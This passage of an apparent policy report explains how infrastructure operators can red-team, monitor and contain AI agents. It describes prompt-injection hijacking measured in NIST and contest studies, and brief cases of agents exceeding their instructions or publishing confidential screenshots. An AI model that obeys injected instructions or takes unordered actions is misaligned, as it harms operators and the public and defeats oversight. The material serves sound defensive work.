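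NIST is more open to AI that acts by itself. Sheh and Stanley's first example is an AI agent that responds to cyberattacks autonomously, within tested guardrails. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, also recommends steps to enable AI-based cyber defences in OT. But a defensive agent can affect the physical process even if nobody intended it to control anything. If it disconnects a controller it has flagged as compromised, it may also stop the pump that the controller runs.

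Separating control loops by speed resolves much of the disagreement about using LLMs in them. Some loops correct a valve several times a second. An LLM isn't useful there, because the task involves a few numbers and a strict deadline, and a simple formula does it better. Planning the next day's pumping is a much slower loop, so an LLM could draft the schedule, ordinary software could check it against the tank's limits, and an operator could approve it. If the LLM failed, the plant would use the previous day's schedule.

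Even for planning, the utility should ask what the LLM adds, because conventional optimisation software already produces pumping schedules and can prove that they stay within the limits. The LLM would be useful mainly for information that arrives as text. For example, it could turn a note that a street will be closed for repairs into a few fields for the optimisation software.

The night-shift argument is a good reason to have an LLM advise the operator, but not to give it control, because it can help during an unfamiliar emergency without being able to operate any equipment. Engineers could also use an LLM at the design stage to help write a new program for the pumps' controller, then review and test the program for as long as they liked before installing it. The plant would then run ordinary, deterministic code that nobody could change by sending an email.

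Better models will weaken the objection about errors, but they won't by themselves remove the objections about timing and certification, and prompt injection remains unsolved even in the leading models. Until that changes, the utility should not connect an LLM to its controllers. If a vendor offers to connect one, the utility should ask what the LLM would do that conventional automation can't.

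## Testing protections, monitoring and responding to incidents

To find out whether its limits on AI work, a utility has to try to break them. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it with permission. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If a vendor advertises a rate of 2%, a buyer still needs to know which attacks the testers tried and what they counted as a success.

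### Planning a test

A test plan should state which attacker the testers imitate, what harm counts as success, how many attempts they will make, and whether they may adapt their attacks to the defences. For the invented utility's maintenance assistant, it might look like this:

| Decision | The utility's choice | Problem with an easier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A stranger who can email the assistant and knows which product it is | Testers who only log in as engineers never try the most exposed route |
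| Success | An order to stop a main pump takes effect | Counting only rude or odd answers misses harmful actions |
| Attempts | 300 differently worded emails | Ten emails would miss a 10% success rate about a third of the time |
| Adaptation | Testers know the defences, see each result and rewrite their emails | A fixed list of old attacks shows only that old attacks fail |

Testers need to define a successful attack carefully because an attack passes through several stages. Suppose 12 of the 300 emails get the model that reads them to follow a hidden instruction, but the software between that model and the ordering tool blocks all 12. The utility should report both figures. Reporting only "0 out of 300" would be misleading because the blocking software was tested against only 12 attacks, and blocking all 12 is compatible with a failure rate of more than 20%. The blocking software is ordinary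 software, so the team can test it directly with thousands of invalid requests, without using a model.

The testers should also include genuine supplier emails and count how many the assistant handles correctly, because an assistant that ignored every email would pass the security test but be useless.

Tests can cause incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model refers to recent disclosures about how models behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers agents that exceed their instructions during training and evaluation. The agencies advise using AI attackers only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. The utility should therefore test a copy of the assistant that has fake credentials and no network route to the plant.

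### OWASP's documents for testers

OWASP's AI Testing Guide describes how to test an AI system's application, model, infrastructure and data. A team that has only tested by typing prompts into a chat window can use the guide to see what it has missed.

The Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) lists requirements that an assessor can check, at three levels of strictness. It is useful in contracts because the buyer, supplier and assessor can all work from the same list.

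The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) helps a team decide which flaws to fix first. It builds on the severity scale on which EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10, and also accounts for agent features such as autonomy, memory and access to tools. A prompt injection flaw should score higher in an agent that can open work orders than in a chatbot that only answers questions.

A buyer can't learn from these documents how often attacks succeed. A supplier might meet a requirement to filter outside text with a filter that misses half of all attacks. A severity score isn't a probability either. Two teams may also judge an agent's autonomy differently, so the utility should record the reasons for each score.

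### What a number of attempts can prove

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. An attacker with a free email account could make those tries in an afternoon, so a system is still at risk even at a success rate that its vendor may consider good.

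A system may still be vulnerable after a test in which every attack fails, just as it may be after a year without reported attacks. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. When every attempt fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a team that wants to show the rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. A single success in 300 attempts raises the limit to about 1.6%.

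Independence means that the result of one attempt gives no information about the next. Sending the same email ten times doesn't meet this condition, because wording that failed once will probably fail again. If the 300 attempts were 30 emails sent ten times each, and the wording alone decided the result, the utility would have run only 30 independent tests, and the limit would be nearly 10%.

Adaptive attackers are a more serious problem because they learn from their failures. Suppose an attacker fails 99 times, then succeeds on the 100th attempt with wording that works 80% of the time. The success rate during this search is 1%, but about 80 of the next 100 emails will succeed if the attacker reuses that wording.

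### Early results from NIST

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much adaptation matters. CAISI staff tested agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used AgentDojo, an open-source set of tests from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. In each test, the agent works on a legitimate task and encounters data containing a malicious instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

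The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so a buyer who had seen only the 11% figure would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about seven.

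The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking tests, although the testers hadn't designed them for those settings. So an attacker may be able to prepare an attack on the utility's assistant without knowing much about the utility.

CAISI also tested five malicious tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the tasks differed widely. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script often worked and could give an attacker access to the whole computer. Stealing large amounts of data worked less often but would still be serious. The utility should report a separate rate for each harm, since an average could combine many false orders for gaskets with one that stops a pump.

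When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, practically every attack would have worked at least once in 25 tries. Evidently, some attacks kept failing while others succeeded quickly. The formula for independent attempts can therefore overstate the danger from an attacker who repeats the same message, although it understates the danger from one who adapts.

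### Measurements from 2026

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a much larger test, a public contest on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents powered by 13 leading models, and they found at least one successful attack against every model.

That result is less informative than it sounds, because there were about 19,000 attempts per model on average, and a single success in 19,000 would be a rate of about 0.005%. But the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and more capable models weren't always more resistant, so a utility can't assume that the most capable model is the safest choice.

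The paper behind the contest, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), shows why success rates need a clear denominator. It counts each chat with an agent as an attempt, but the automated judge scored only the attacks that participants submitted. If someone tries 1,000 chats, submits 50 and succeeds with ten, the success rate is 1% by attempts or 20% by submissions, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure.

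The researchers switched off extended reasoning in most models to make the comparison fairer, so a company that leaves it on might see different results. The models included Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their developers have since replaced all of these with newer models.

The finding on how attacks transfer between models is likely to hold for longer. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was less likely. A demanding test of a cheap model should therefore start with attacks that beat the most resistant models. Testing a resistant model with attacks that beat weaker ones can give false reassurance. If the utility's provider replaces the assistant's model, the utility should rerun its old attacks and then have testers write new ones.

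For newer models, much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. As with any failed attempt to break a system, this result depends on how hard people tried. A jailbreak by a user is also a different attack from an instruction hidden in an email. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards block some harmless requests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the company's November system card, which has a separate section on prompt injection in agents. A buyer should check such a section for the four choices in the utility's test plan.

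Companies' test results are hard to compare because each company uses different attacks and counts success differently. Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed the responses to NIST's request for information on agent security and found that standardised evaluation was among the most frequent requests. A standard test would make comparison easier, but developers would soon train their models to pass it, so the utility would still need testers who adapt their attacks.

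### What NIST's proof shows

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that bears on whether developers can ever finish this work. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) proved that no finite set of guardrails, the rules meant to stop a model from doing something prohibited, can withstand every adversarial prompt.

The proof builds on a 1931 result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of these statements as a new rule creates a larger set that has unprovable true statements of its own. Vassilev applies this reasoning to guardrails. A developer can add a rule against each prompt that gets past them, but the new set of rules is still finite, so some other prompt will succeed.

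The result assumes that the guardrails stay fixed while an attacker can keep searching for a prompt that gets past them. The system also has to interpret ordinary language, in which people can phrase a harmful request in practically unlimited ways. A guardrail that refused every request would be secure, but nobody would use the system.

The proof doesn't show how many successful prompts exist or how long it would take to find one, and NIST notes that it doesn't give attackers a method for finding them. A well-defended assistant might go years without being successfully attacked. The proof also doesn't show that constant updating will eventually make a system secure, since every updated set of guardrails is still finite.

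Vassilev told NIST that whatever defenses are built around an AI system, there could be a prompt that defeats them. That claim is too broad if it includes physical and software limits outside the model. A float switch that cuts power to a pump doesn't take prompts as input, and a work-order system can't carry out a command it doesn't support. The proof is a good reason to rely more on such limits.

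Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly. The goal is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. If each attempt costs ten cents and independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker spends an average of $10 per success. If better guardrails reduce the success rate to 0.01%, the average rises to $1,000, and an attack that brings in $500 is no longer profitable. The utility could also make attacks unprofitable by limiting the assistant's permissions so that a successful attack brings in less than $10.

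This reasoning applies best to criminals who want money. The attackers who disrupted US water systems in 2026 were linked to a foreign government, and a government may be willing to lose money on an attack. Against such attackers, the utility has to judge each limit by the damage it would prevent.

### What to log and watch

If some attacks will succeed, the utility has to be able to notice them and reconstruct what happened. A conventional log might show that the assistant opened a work order at 3:12 p.m. but not which of the documents it had read led it to do so. The utility should record:

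| What to record | How it helps after an incident |
|---|---|
| The user, the agent's own identity and the time | Separates the agent's actions from those of staff |
| The model version and the developer's instructions | Shows whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Each document or email the agent read, with a saved copy | Preserves the malicious text even if somebody deletes the original |
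| Each tool request, including refused ones | Shows what the attacker tried as well as what worked |
| Each approval, with the request as the supervisor saw it | Shows whether the screen misled the supervisor |
| Each change to memory, with its source | Lets staff remove false entries without erasing everything |

The utility should keep its logs for longer than the attack might stay hidden. If the assistant keeps memories for 30 days and staff may take 60 days to notice a problem, that means at least 90 days. The logs will contain confidential text, so the utility should restrict access to them and store them where the assistant can't read or change them.

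Refused requests are among the most useful warning signs. The assistant has no reason to try to delete a work order, so even one attempt deserves attention. Staff should also look for logins from unfamiliar addresses, a sudden rise in token use, and work orders that the assistant opened just after reading an outsider's email. The utility could add a decoy, such as a fake password file that no task requires. Anyone or anything that opens the file is probably searching for secrets, so the decoy should cause few false alarms.

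The pump model needs different checks because a successful attack on it may produce no alert. Once a week, the utility could replay the readings from an old bearing failure through a test connection and confirm that the model still raises an alarm. Mechanics should also report worn bearings that the model missed.

The utility has to test the monitoring too. NIST, NSA and CISA list validating and securing monitors as one of their ten key practices. A simple test is to send the assistant a harmless email with a hidden instruction at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and measure how long a person takes to respond. If nobody reads the alert until Monday, the utility can record an attack but can't respond in time to stop it.

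Advice on monitoring is still incomplete. In AI 800-4, a March report on open problems in monitoring AI after deployment, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

### Isolating the system

The first hours go better if staff have already decided what they can switch off. Saul (2026), who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, recommends four preparations. Companies should list the accounts and keys that software uses, map data flows, document how each system fails and draw up a decision tree for containing an attack. The utility already has the first two in its inventory. Its decision tree might begin like this:

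| Suspected problem | What to cut off first | How work continues |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant follows an instruction from an email | Its accounts in the work-order and parts systems | Engineers search the manuals and open orders themselves |
| Someone has stolen one of the assistant's tokens | The token and any credential that can create new ones | The same, until the assistant has new credentials |
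| The pump model misses real faults | Its alerts | Operators use fixed alarm limits and inspect the pumps more often |
| A model that controls pumps gives strange commands | Its commands, once conventional control has taken over | Conventional automation or manual operation |

Staff should block the assistant's accounts in the systems it uses, because changing a setting in the assistant may not stop an attacker who has copied its token. But cutting off the model that controls pumps could stop the pumps if nothing replaces it. Saul suggests asking what a company can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

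The decision to disconnect the assistant can't wait for a meeting. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA has issued defensive guidance as AI-assisted attacks on government agencies and critical infrastructure become more pervasive. The utility should give the engineer on duty written authority to disconnect the assistant at any hour without fear of blame for a false alarm. It can tolerate many false alarms if engineers can work without the assistant for a few hours. For a system that controls pumps, an operator should make the decision, because a sudden change could be dangerous.

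Staff should save the logs, the assistant's memory and a copy of its settings before restarting anything, because a restart may erase evidence of how the attacker got in. But if saving the evidence would let the damage continue, they should stop the damage first.

Staff then revoke the credential they know the attacker used and every credential the assistant could read, and confirm that the old ones no longer work. Some systems accept a token until it expires, even after an administrator has disabled the account. The utility's tokens last 15 minutes and its cap is ten orders an hour, so an attacker could still open up to ten orders before the token expired. The work-order system should therefore be able to block the assistant immediately.

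### Restoring a clean system

Restoring a recent backup may bring the attack back. Suppose a malicious note entered the assistant's memory on March 3 and staff discovered it on March 24. Any backup made in between may contain the note, so the last clean one is from March 2, and restoring it would lose three weeks of legitimate memories. If each memory has a recorded source, staff can remove only the entries that came from the note, including any summaries the assistant wrote from it. They also have to remove the note from the work orders and the search index, or the assistant will read it again.

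Suppose an intruder started falsifying readings in February, the vendor retrained the pump model on them in April, and staff found the intrusion in May. The utility should restore the January version after checking its file hash. The vendor should leave the readings from February to May out of future training unless somebody can verify them. If the base model may contain a backdoor, an older version from the same developer might contain it too, so the utility may have to change models.

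The utility must also reverse what the system did. Staff should review every work order the assistant opened after March 3, starting with those that affected equipment. A mechanic may already have acted on a false order, so staff have to inspect the pump as well as correct the record.

Before reconnecting the assistant, testers should repeat the attack and try new versions of it. NIST, NSA and CISA advise verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The utility could then restore the assistant's permissions in stages, but it should leave the ordering tool off if it can't explain how the attack happened.

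Staff can practise all this in an exercise. The utility could disable the assistant without warning on an ordinary weekday and see whether engineers can find the manuals, open orders and reach the supplier by phone. Engineers should write down what they do by hand so that someone can enter it later. CISA has run larger exercises of this kind, and its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes one in which AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft plan for working together on AI incidents.

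### Gaps in handling AI incidents

NIST's general guide to incident response is SP 800-61, whose third revision dates from 2025. NIST designed it around the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework, so preparation and recovery are part of everyday security management. The guide is suitable for incidents such as a stolen password or an infected server, but the workshop behind IR 8621 examined where AI incidents need more than it provides.

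After an attack on the utility's assistant, the model provider may hold the record of what the model received, the firm that built the assistant may hold the tool requests, and the utility has the work orders. None of them can reconstruct the attack alone, and the provider may delete its records before anyone asks for them. In its summary of IR 8621, NIST lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. Until NIST produces that guidance, the utility should settle these matters in its contracts, including how long each company keeps its logs and how quickly it will hand them over.

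Another gap is what counts as an AI incident. IR 8621 covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. At the workshop, NIST proposed two projects, one to update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and another to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The agents that published confidential screenshots on GitHub would probably qualify, but an agent that did the same because of a prompt injection would not, because the agencies treat it as following an attacker's instruction. In the first hour, the utility may not know which kind of incident it has, so it needs one plan that covers both.

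Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, distinguishes AI that is the target of an attack from AI used to deceive people or help an attacker do more. A convincing AI-written phishing email falls outside the definition NIST was using with CISA, because it doesn't attack an AI system. Nelson asked the workshop which incidents would justify new guidance. The Monterrey intrusion is a useful test case for that question, because the water utility needed to respond faster but had no AI of its own to isolate.

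Small operators can base their plan on a published template or framework. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* is a template that other agencies can fill in, with phases from preparation to post-incident review. It draws on an older edition of SP 800-61, so users should compare it with the 2025 revision. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, has published a longer framework with a quick-start guide. Either could save a small utility some work, but the utility would have to add the steps for keeping its pumps running.

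The plan should also list whom to notify. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes ongoing sharing of safety information from formal reports to a designated authority. The utility may want to warn other utilities about a malicious email within hours, before it knows enough to complete a formal report. The utility should also record near misses. If the ordering software blocks a dangerous order, nobody is harmed, but the utility learns that an attacker got past the model and that one remaining safeguard stopped the attack.

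## Who must follow the guidance, and whether it is enough

No law requires most private companies to follow NIST's or OWASP's guidance on AI, but regulators, customers, insurers and courts can each make it mandatory for a company.

### How voluntary guidance becomes compulsory

Federal agencies have the least choice about following the guidance. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes certain NIST standards compulsory for them, and one of these standards requires agencies to choose controls from SP 800-53. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, therefore has to use SP 800-53, while a private power company doesn't.

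Agencies pass the same controls on to suppliers through procurement. A cloud company that wants to host agencies' data generally needs approval through FedRAMP, a programme that takes its baselines from SP 800-53. A contractor that knowingly lies about its security can face a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss. The invented utility could benefit from these controls if its model provider also sells to agencies, but only by buying the version of the service that has them.

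Industry regulators mostly write their own rules, though these may give weight to NIST's work. When the federal health department sets a penalty for a hospital, a 2021 law requires it to consider whether the hospital has followed recognised security practices, including NIST's, for the previous 12 months. KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that regulators may come to use the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for diligence. That would be premature while the profile is still a draft and NIST wants to drop the priorities it sets.

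The quickest way for the utility to make a supplier meet an OWASP standard is to name the standard in their contract. Insurers ask about safeguards before they sell a policy, and a customer that answers wrongly can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy because the customer had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. The utility therefore shouldn't tell an insurer that a person approves everything its assistant does if supervisors check only pump shutdowns and expensive orders.

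Courts may ask what reasonable care required. One well-known test comes from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose independent safety shutdowns would cost the utility $30,000 a year and remove a 1% yearly chance of an outage that costs everyone affected $5 million. *P* × *L* is $50,000, which is more than the shutdowns cost, so leaving them out looks careless. Following common practice isn't always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time.

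NIST's and OWASP's documents can be evidence in such a case. Both organisations have warned publicly that prompt injection will sometimes succeed, so a company that gave an assistant unlimited permissions would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable. Following guidance can also protect a company. Ohio, for example, offers a defence against some data breach lawsuits to companies whose security programmes reasonably follow a recognised framework, such as the CSF or SP 800-53. It is unclear whether that defence would help a utility whose AI caused physical damage, such as a burst water main.

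### What a US operator has to do in December 2026

No general federal law requires private infrastructure operators to secure AI in a particular way. Each binding rule covers computers or data in one industry and applies to AI that falls within its scope.

| Operator | Main binding rules | How they affect AI |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies and federally owned utilities | The 2014 Act, NIST's compulsory standards and CISA's directives | AI systems need SP 800-53 controls, as other systems do |
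| Companies on the high-voltage power grid | Critical infrastructure protection standards, with penalties that can exceed $1 million a day | They cover a system whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes |
| Pipelines that the government has named as critical | Security directives from the Transportation Security Administration | A new AI connection must not break the separation between IT and OT |
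| Hospitals | The HIPAA Security Rule | It covers any AI that handles electronic patient records, including one that a supplier runs |
| Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 | A risk assessment every five years has to include computers and automated systems |

None of these rules requires a private operator to follow NIST's AI guidance or an OWASP list. A 2022 law also requires many operators to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but only once CISA's detailed rule takes effect.

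The water rules are among the weakest. If the invented utility serves 20,000 people, it had to certify a new risk assessment to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by June 30, 2026, and has six months from then to certify an updated emergency plan. It doesn't have to send the EPA the assessment, so a poor one may go unnoticed. In 2023 the EPA tried to add cybersecurity to existing state inspections, but withdrew the plan after several states and water associations sued. The utility could legally connect an LLM to its pumps as long as it considered the risk and met the ordinary safe-water rules.

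The European Union has more binding law. Its NIS2 directive, which member states had to adopt by October 17, 2024, requires larger operators in sectors such as energy, water and health to manage cyber risks and give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of connected products have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting since September 11, 2026, and the main security requirements apply from December 11, 2027. The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and requires such systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Those duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators have moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The duties would probably cover a model that enforced a pump's safety limits, but not the maintenance assistant.

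### The executive orders of 2026

An executive order directs federal agencies but can't by itself impose general duties on a private water utility. The most important order for infrastructure is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gives CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian agencies' systems. A week later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says* that agencies would have to plan first for the most devastating attacks.

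The government is offering operators help instead of imposing duties on them. CISA has to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including access to some of the most capable AI models "where appropriate". The Treasury has to set up a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and operators voluntarily work together to find software flaws, confirm them and decide which to patch first.

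The order also calls for a voluntary scheme for AI developers. The National Security Agency decides whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, some of which may be infrastructure operators looking for weaknesses in their own systems. The order rules out using this section to require licences for new models.

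The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several weaknesses. The scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027. A central store of unpatched flaws would also attract attackers. The paper notes that the administration has gone beyond voluntary measures by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced hacking abilities.

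Two other orders matter less here. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on cyber threats to the military and intelligence services lists a March order against cybercrime and fraud that target families, businesses and critical infrastructure. The September order on "Super Intelligence" mainly changed federal terminology. The White House announced it with an industry accord, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

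CISA may struggle to do its part. The agency is rebuilding after staffing cuts and has scheduled a year-long review of what it can do, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. The White House has also created an AI task force, but public discussion of it has left CISA out. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, experts told Geller (2026) that without CISA, the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators.

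### Five criticisms of the guidance

Critics say the drafts lag behind the technology. Companies already use agents, but NIST has not yet drafted its overlay for them. Defenders reply that law would be slower, and the EU's postponement supports them, since legislators had to amend a statute to change a date. But flexible guidance can adapt quickly only if it is finished, and NIST's overlays are behind schedule. The delay does the least harm where older advice still applies. Least privilege, for example, was good practice before LLMs existed, and a company can remove an agent's unused tools without a new overlay.

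The documents also overlap. A team securing one assistant could reasonably consult two OWASP lists, the attack taxonomy, two NIST frameworks, a control catalogue and the joint guidance on agents. NIST and OWASP could argue that each document has its own purpose and that mappings connect them. That arrangement suits a bank whose compliance department can assign each document to a specialist, but the mappings add to what a small operator has to read.

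Staff time is a harder problem. If a utility's only IT employee works 20 hours a week and spends one hour on each of the nearly 300 items in SP 800-53's moderate baseline, a first pass takes about 15 weeks and leaves no time for other IT work. Defenders of voluntary guidance point out that users can tailor it and start with the most important parts, but small utilities lack the expertise to identify those parts. NIST would therefore help them more by publishing a short ranked list of controls than by completing another volume.

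OWASP's sponsors sell the kinds of products its lists call for. The project's defenders argue that open processes limit sponsors' influence, because outsiders can join the work and challenge a draft. This works only if people who don't sell security have time to take part. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that most cybersecurity advice to policymakers comes from security vendors and very large companies, whose main concern is keeping data confidential. It offers no figures, but the claim is plausible, because a vendor can pay someone to attend meetings while a rural water plant needs its staff at work. The lists are some evidence against serious bias, since OWASP's main remedies for excessive agency are removing tools and narrowing permissions, which don't require buying a product.

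The most serious criticism is that voluntary rules leave the public bearing the risk. In the example of the safety shutdowns, suppose the utility would bear $1 million of the $5 million cost of an outage and its customers would bear the rest. The shutdowns would then save the utility an average of $10,000 a year but cost it $30,000. A manager who looked only at the utility's accounts would reject them, although they are worth $50,000 a year to the utility and its customers together. Lawsuits only partly correct this, because many public utilities have some immunity and courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, such as a restaurant's lost business when the water is off.

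Defenders of voluntary guidance answer that premature mandates would lock in bad practices, and this is a real danger. If Congress had passed a law on prompt injection in 2023, it might well have required a filter on every input. Companies would have bought filters to satisfy inspectors, and many would have paid less attention to limiting permissions, which NIST and OWASP now treat as essential.

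The argument is much weaker for basic precautions. Internet-facing controllers and default passwords left US water systems open to attack in 2026, and a rule against them wouldn't go out of date. Lawmakers could also require a result and leave the method open. For example, they could say that no message from outside may stop a main pump without a person's approval. An operator could meet that rule with today's software or with something better in 2030.

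A mandate still needs money and enforcement. Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reports that federal agencies haven't met OT security requirements that already apply to them, according to government auditors. A coalition now wants CISA to issue a binding directive on OT security. Federal agencies have security staff, so a small utility given the same requirements and no funding would probably fall further behind. Mandates are therefore easiest to justify when they are limited to a few basic rules and come with money for those who can't afford to follow them.

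### Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each with a lead agency. The advocacy group ARI wants the president to add AI. The proposed sector would cover the companies that develop models, the data centres that run them, the makers of specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Power and water would remain separate sectors, although equipment built specifically for a data centre could count as part of the AI sector.

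ARI relies on four tests that CISA proposed for judging a new sector. The sector must be a group of assets with common functions, its disruption must be debilitating, existing arrangements must be inadequate, and coordination must bring a real benefit. AI probably meets the disruption test already, or soon will, because so many companies depend on a few model providers. It is more doubtful that existing arrangements are inadequate, since data centres and software companies already fall largely within the information technology sector, which CISA leads.

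*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) lists practical benefits of designation such as incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often free of charge. Designation wouldn't by itself create binding security rules, so ARI also asks Congress to let the executive branch set minimum standards for AI infrastructure.

ARI wants CISA to lead the sector because the agency already manages eight others and is used to problems that cross industries. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that frontier models will one day count as critical infrastructure, either in a new sector or in an existing one. But he noted that the space and cloud industries have made similar requests, and predicted a fight over who would lead. That prediction is somewhat more plausible because Executive Order 14409 puts the Treasury in charge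 of the clearinghouse and gives CISA a supporting role.

A more basic objection is that the government should ask which functions would stop if a model provider failed, whatever sector the provider belongs to. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes how early federal attempts to list critical assets produced inconsistent results, and how policy then shifted towards protecting functions, such as supplying water, across all the systems they depend on. Designation could help the government identify the functions at risk if it led AI companies to disclose which utilities depend on them. If it led only to another coordinating council, the invented utility would gain very little.

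### Carnegie's agenda and help for small operators

*Load-Bearing*, a paper for Carnegie by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, approaches the problem from the users' side. It applies practices that made earlier technologies safer to adopt to AI in infrastructure, and makes recommendations for federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies. The aim is resilience, meaning that essential services keep running or recover quickly when the AI fails.

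Pendleton and colleagues argue for acting now mainly because reversing course will be very expensive once operators have built AI into their core systems. They also argue that the momentum behind AI is strong enough to withstand such measures. This second argument is convincing for AI companies, which are attracting hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, but less so for a water utility, which pays for its backup pumps and manual drills out of customers' bills. Any plan that relies on the AI industry's wealth needs a way to move some of it to the operators, for instance by having AI suppliers pay for the safe return to manual control.

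Other proposals cover similar ground. *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) proposes a national compact on AI built around "capability, control, and continuity", with clear accountability and safeguards for infrastructure. The OT Cyber Coalition makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration and wants operational resilience to become a central aim of AI security policy. Its members include companies that sell OT security, but the attacks on water systems justify its first group of recommendations, which concerns baseline cybersecurity. At an event described in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026), experts called for closer cooperation between AI developers and infrastructure providers.

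The Institute for Security and Technology's Fragile Foundations Sprint focuses on operators who can't follow most of this guidance. Its organisers call them "cyber-poor" and doubt that they will ever run AI-powered defences. Its ideas include a "Day Without Internet" drill, in which a plant practises running by hand; a "cash for clunkers" scheme to replace equipment that no longer gets security updates; model contract clauses; and a short list of questions for suppliers and insurers. The group plans to present its recommendations on December 9, according to the institute's *100 Days Later* (2026).

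The contract clauses may be the best value, because one lawyer could write them once for thousands of utilities. A supplier that refuses one small utility will find it harder to refuse when every customer sends the same clause. Replacing old controllers would cost far more, but it would remove weaknesses that contracts can't.

The government is also trying direct help. *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Project Lifeline 250, which will give South Carolina hospitals free cybersecurity assistance, following an earlier effort with water systems in Texas. Outside experts can take a controller off the internet in an afternoon, but keeping it off is harder because someone at the utility has to notice if a contractor later reconnects it to avoid a long drive. Free help should therefore include return visits or pay for an engineer shared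 by several small utilities.
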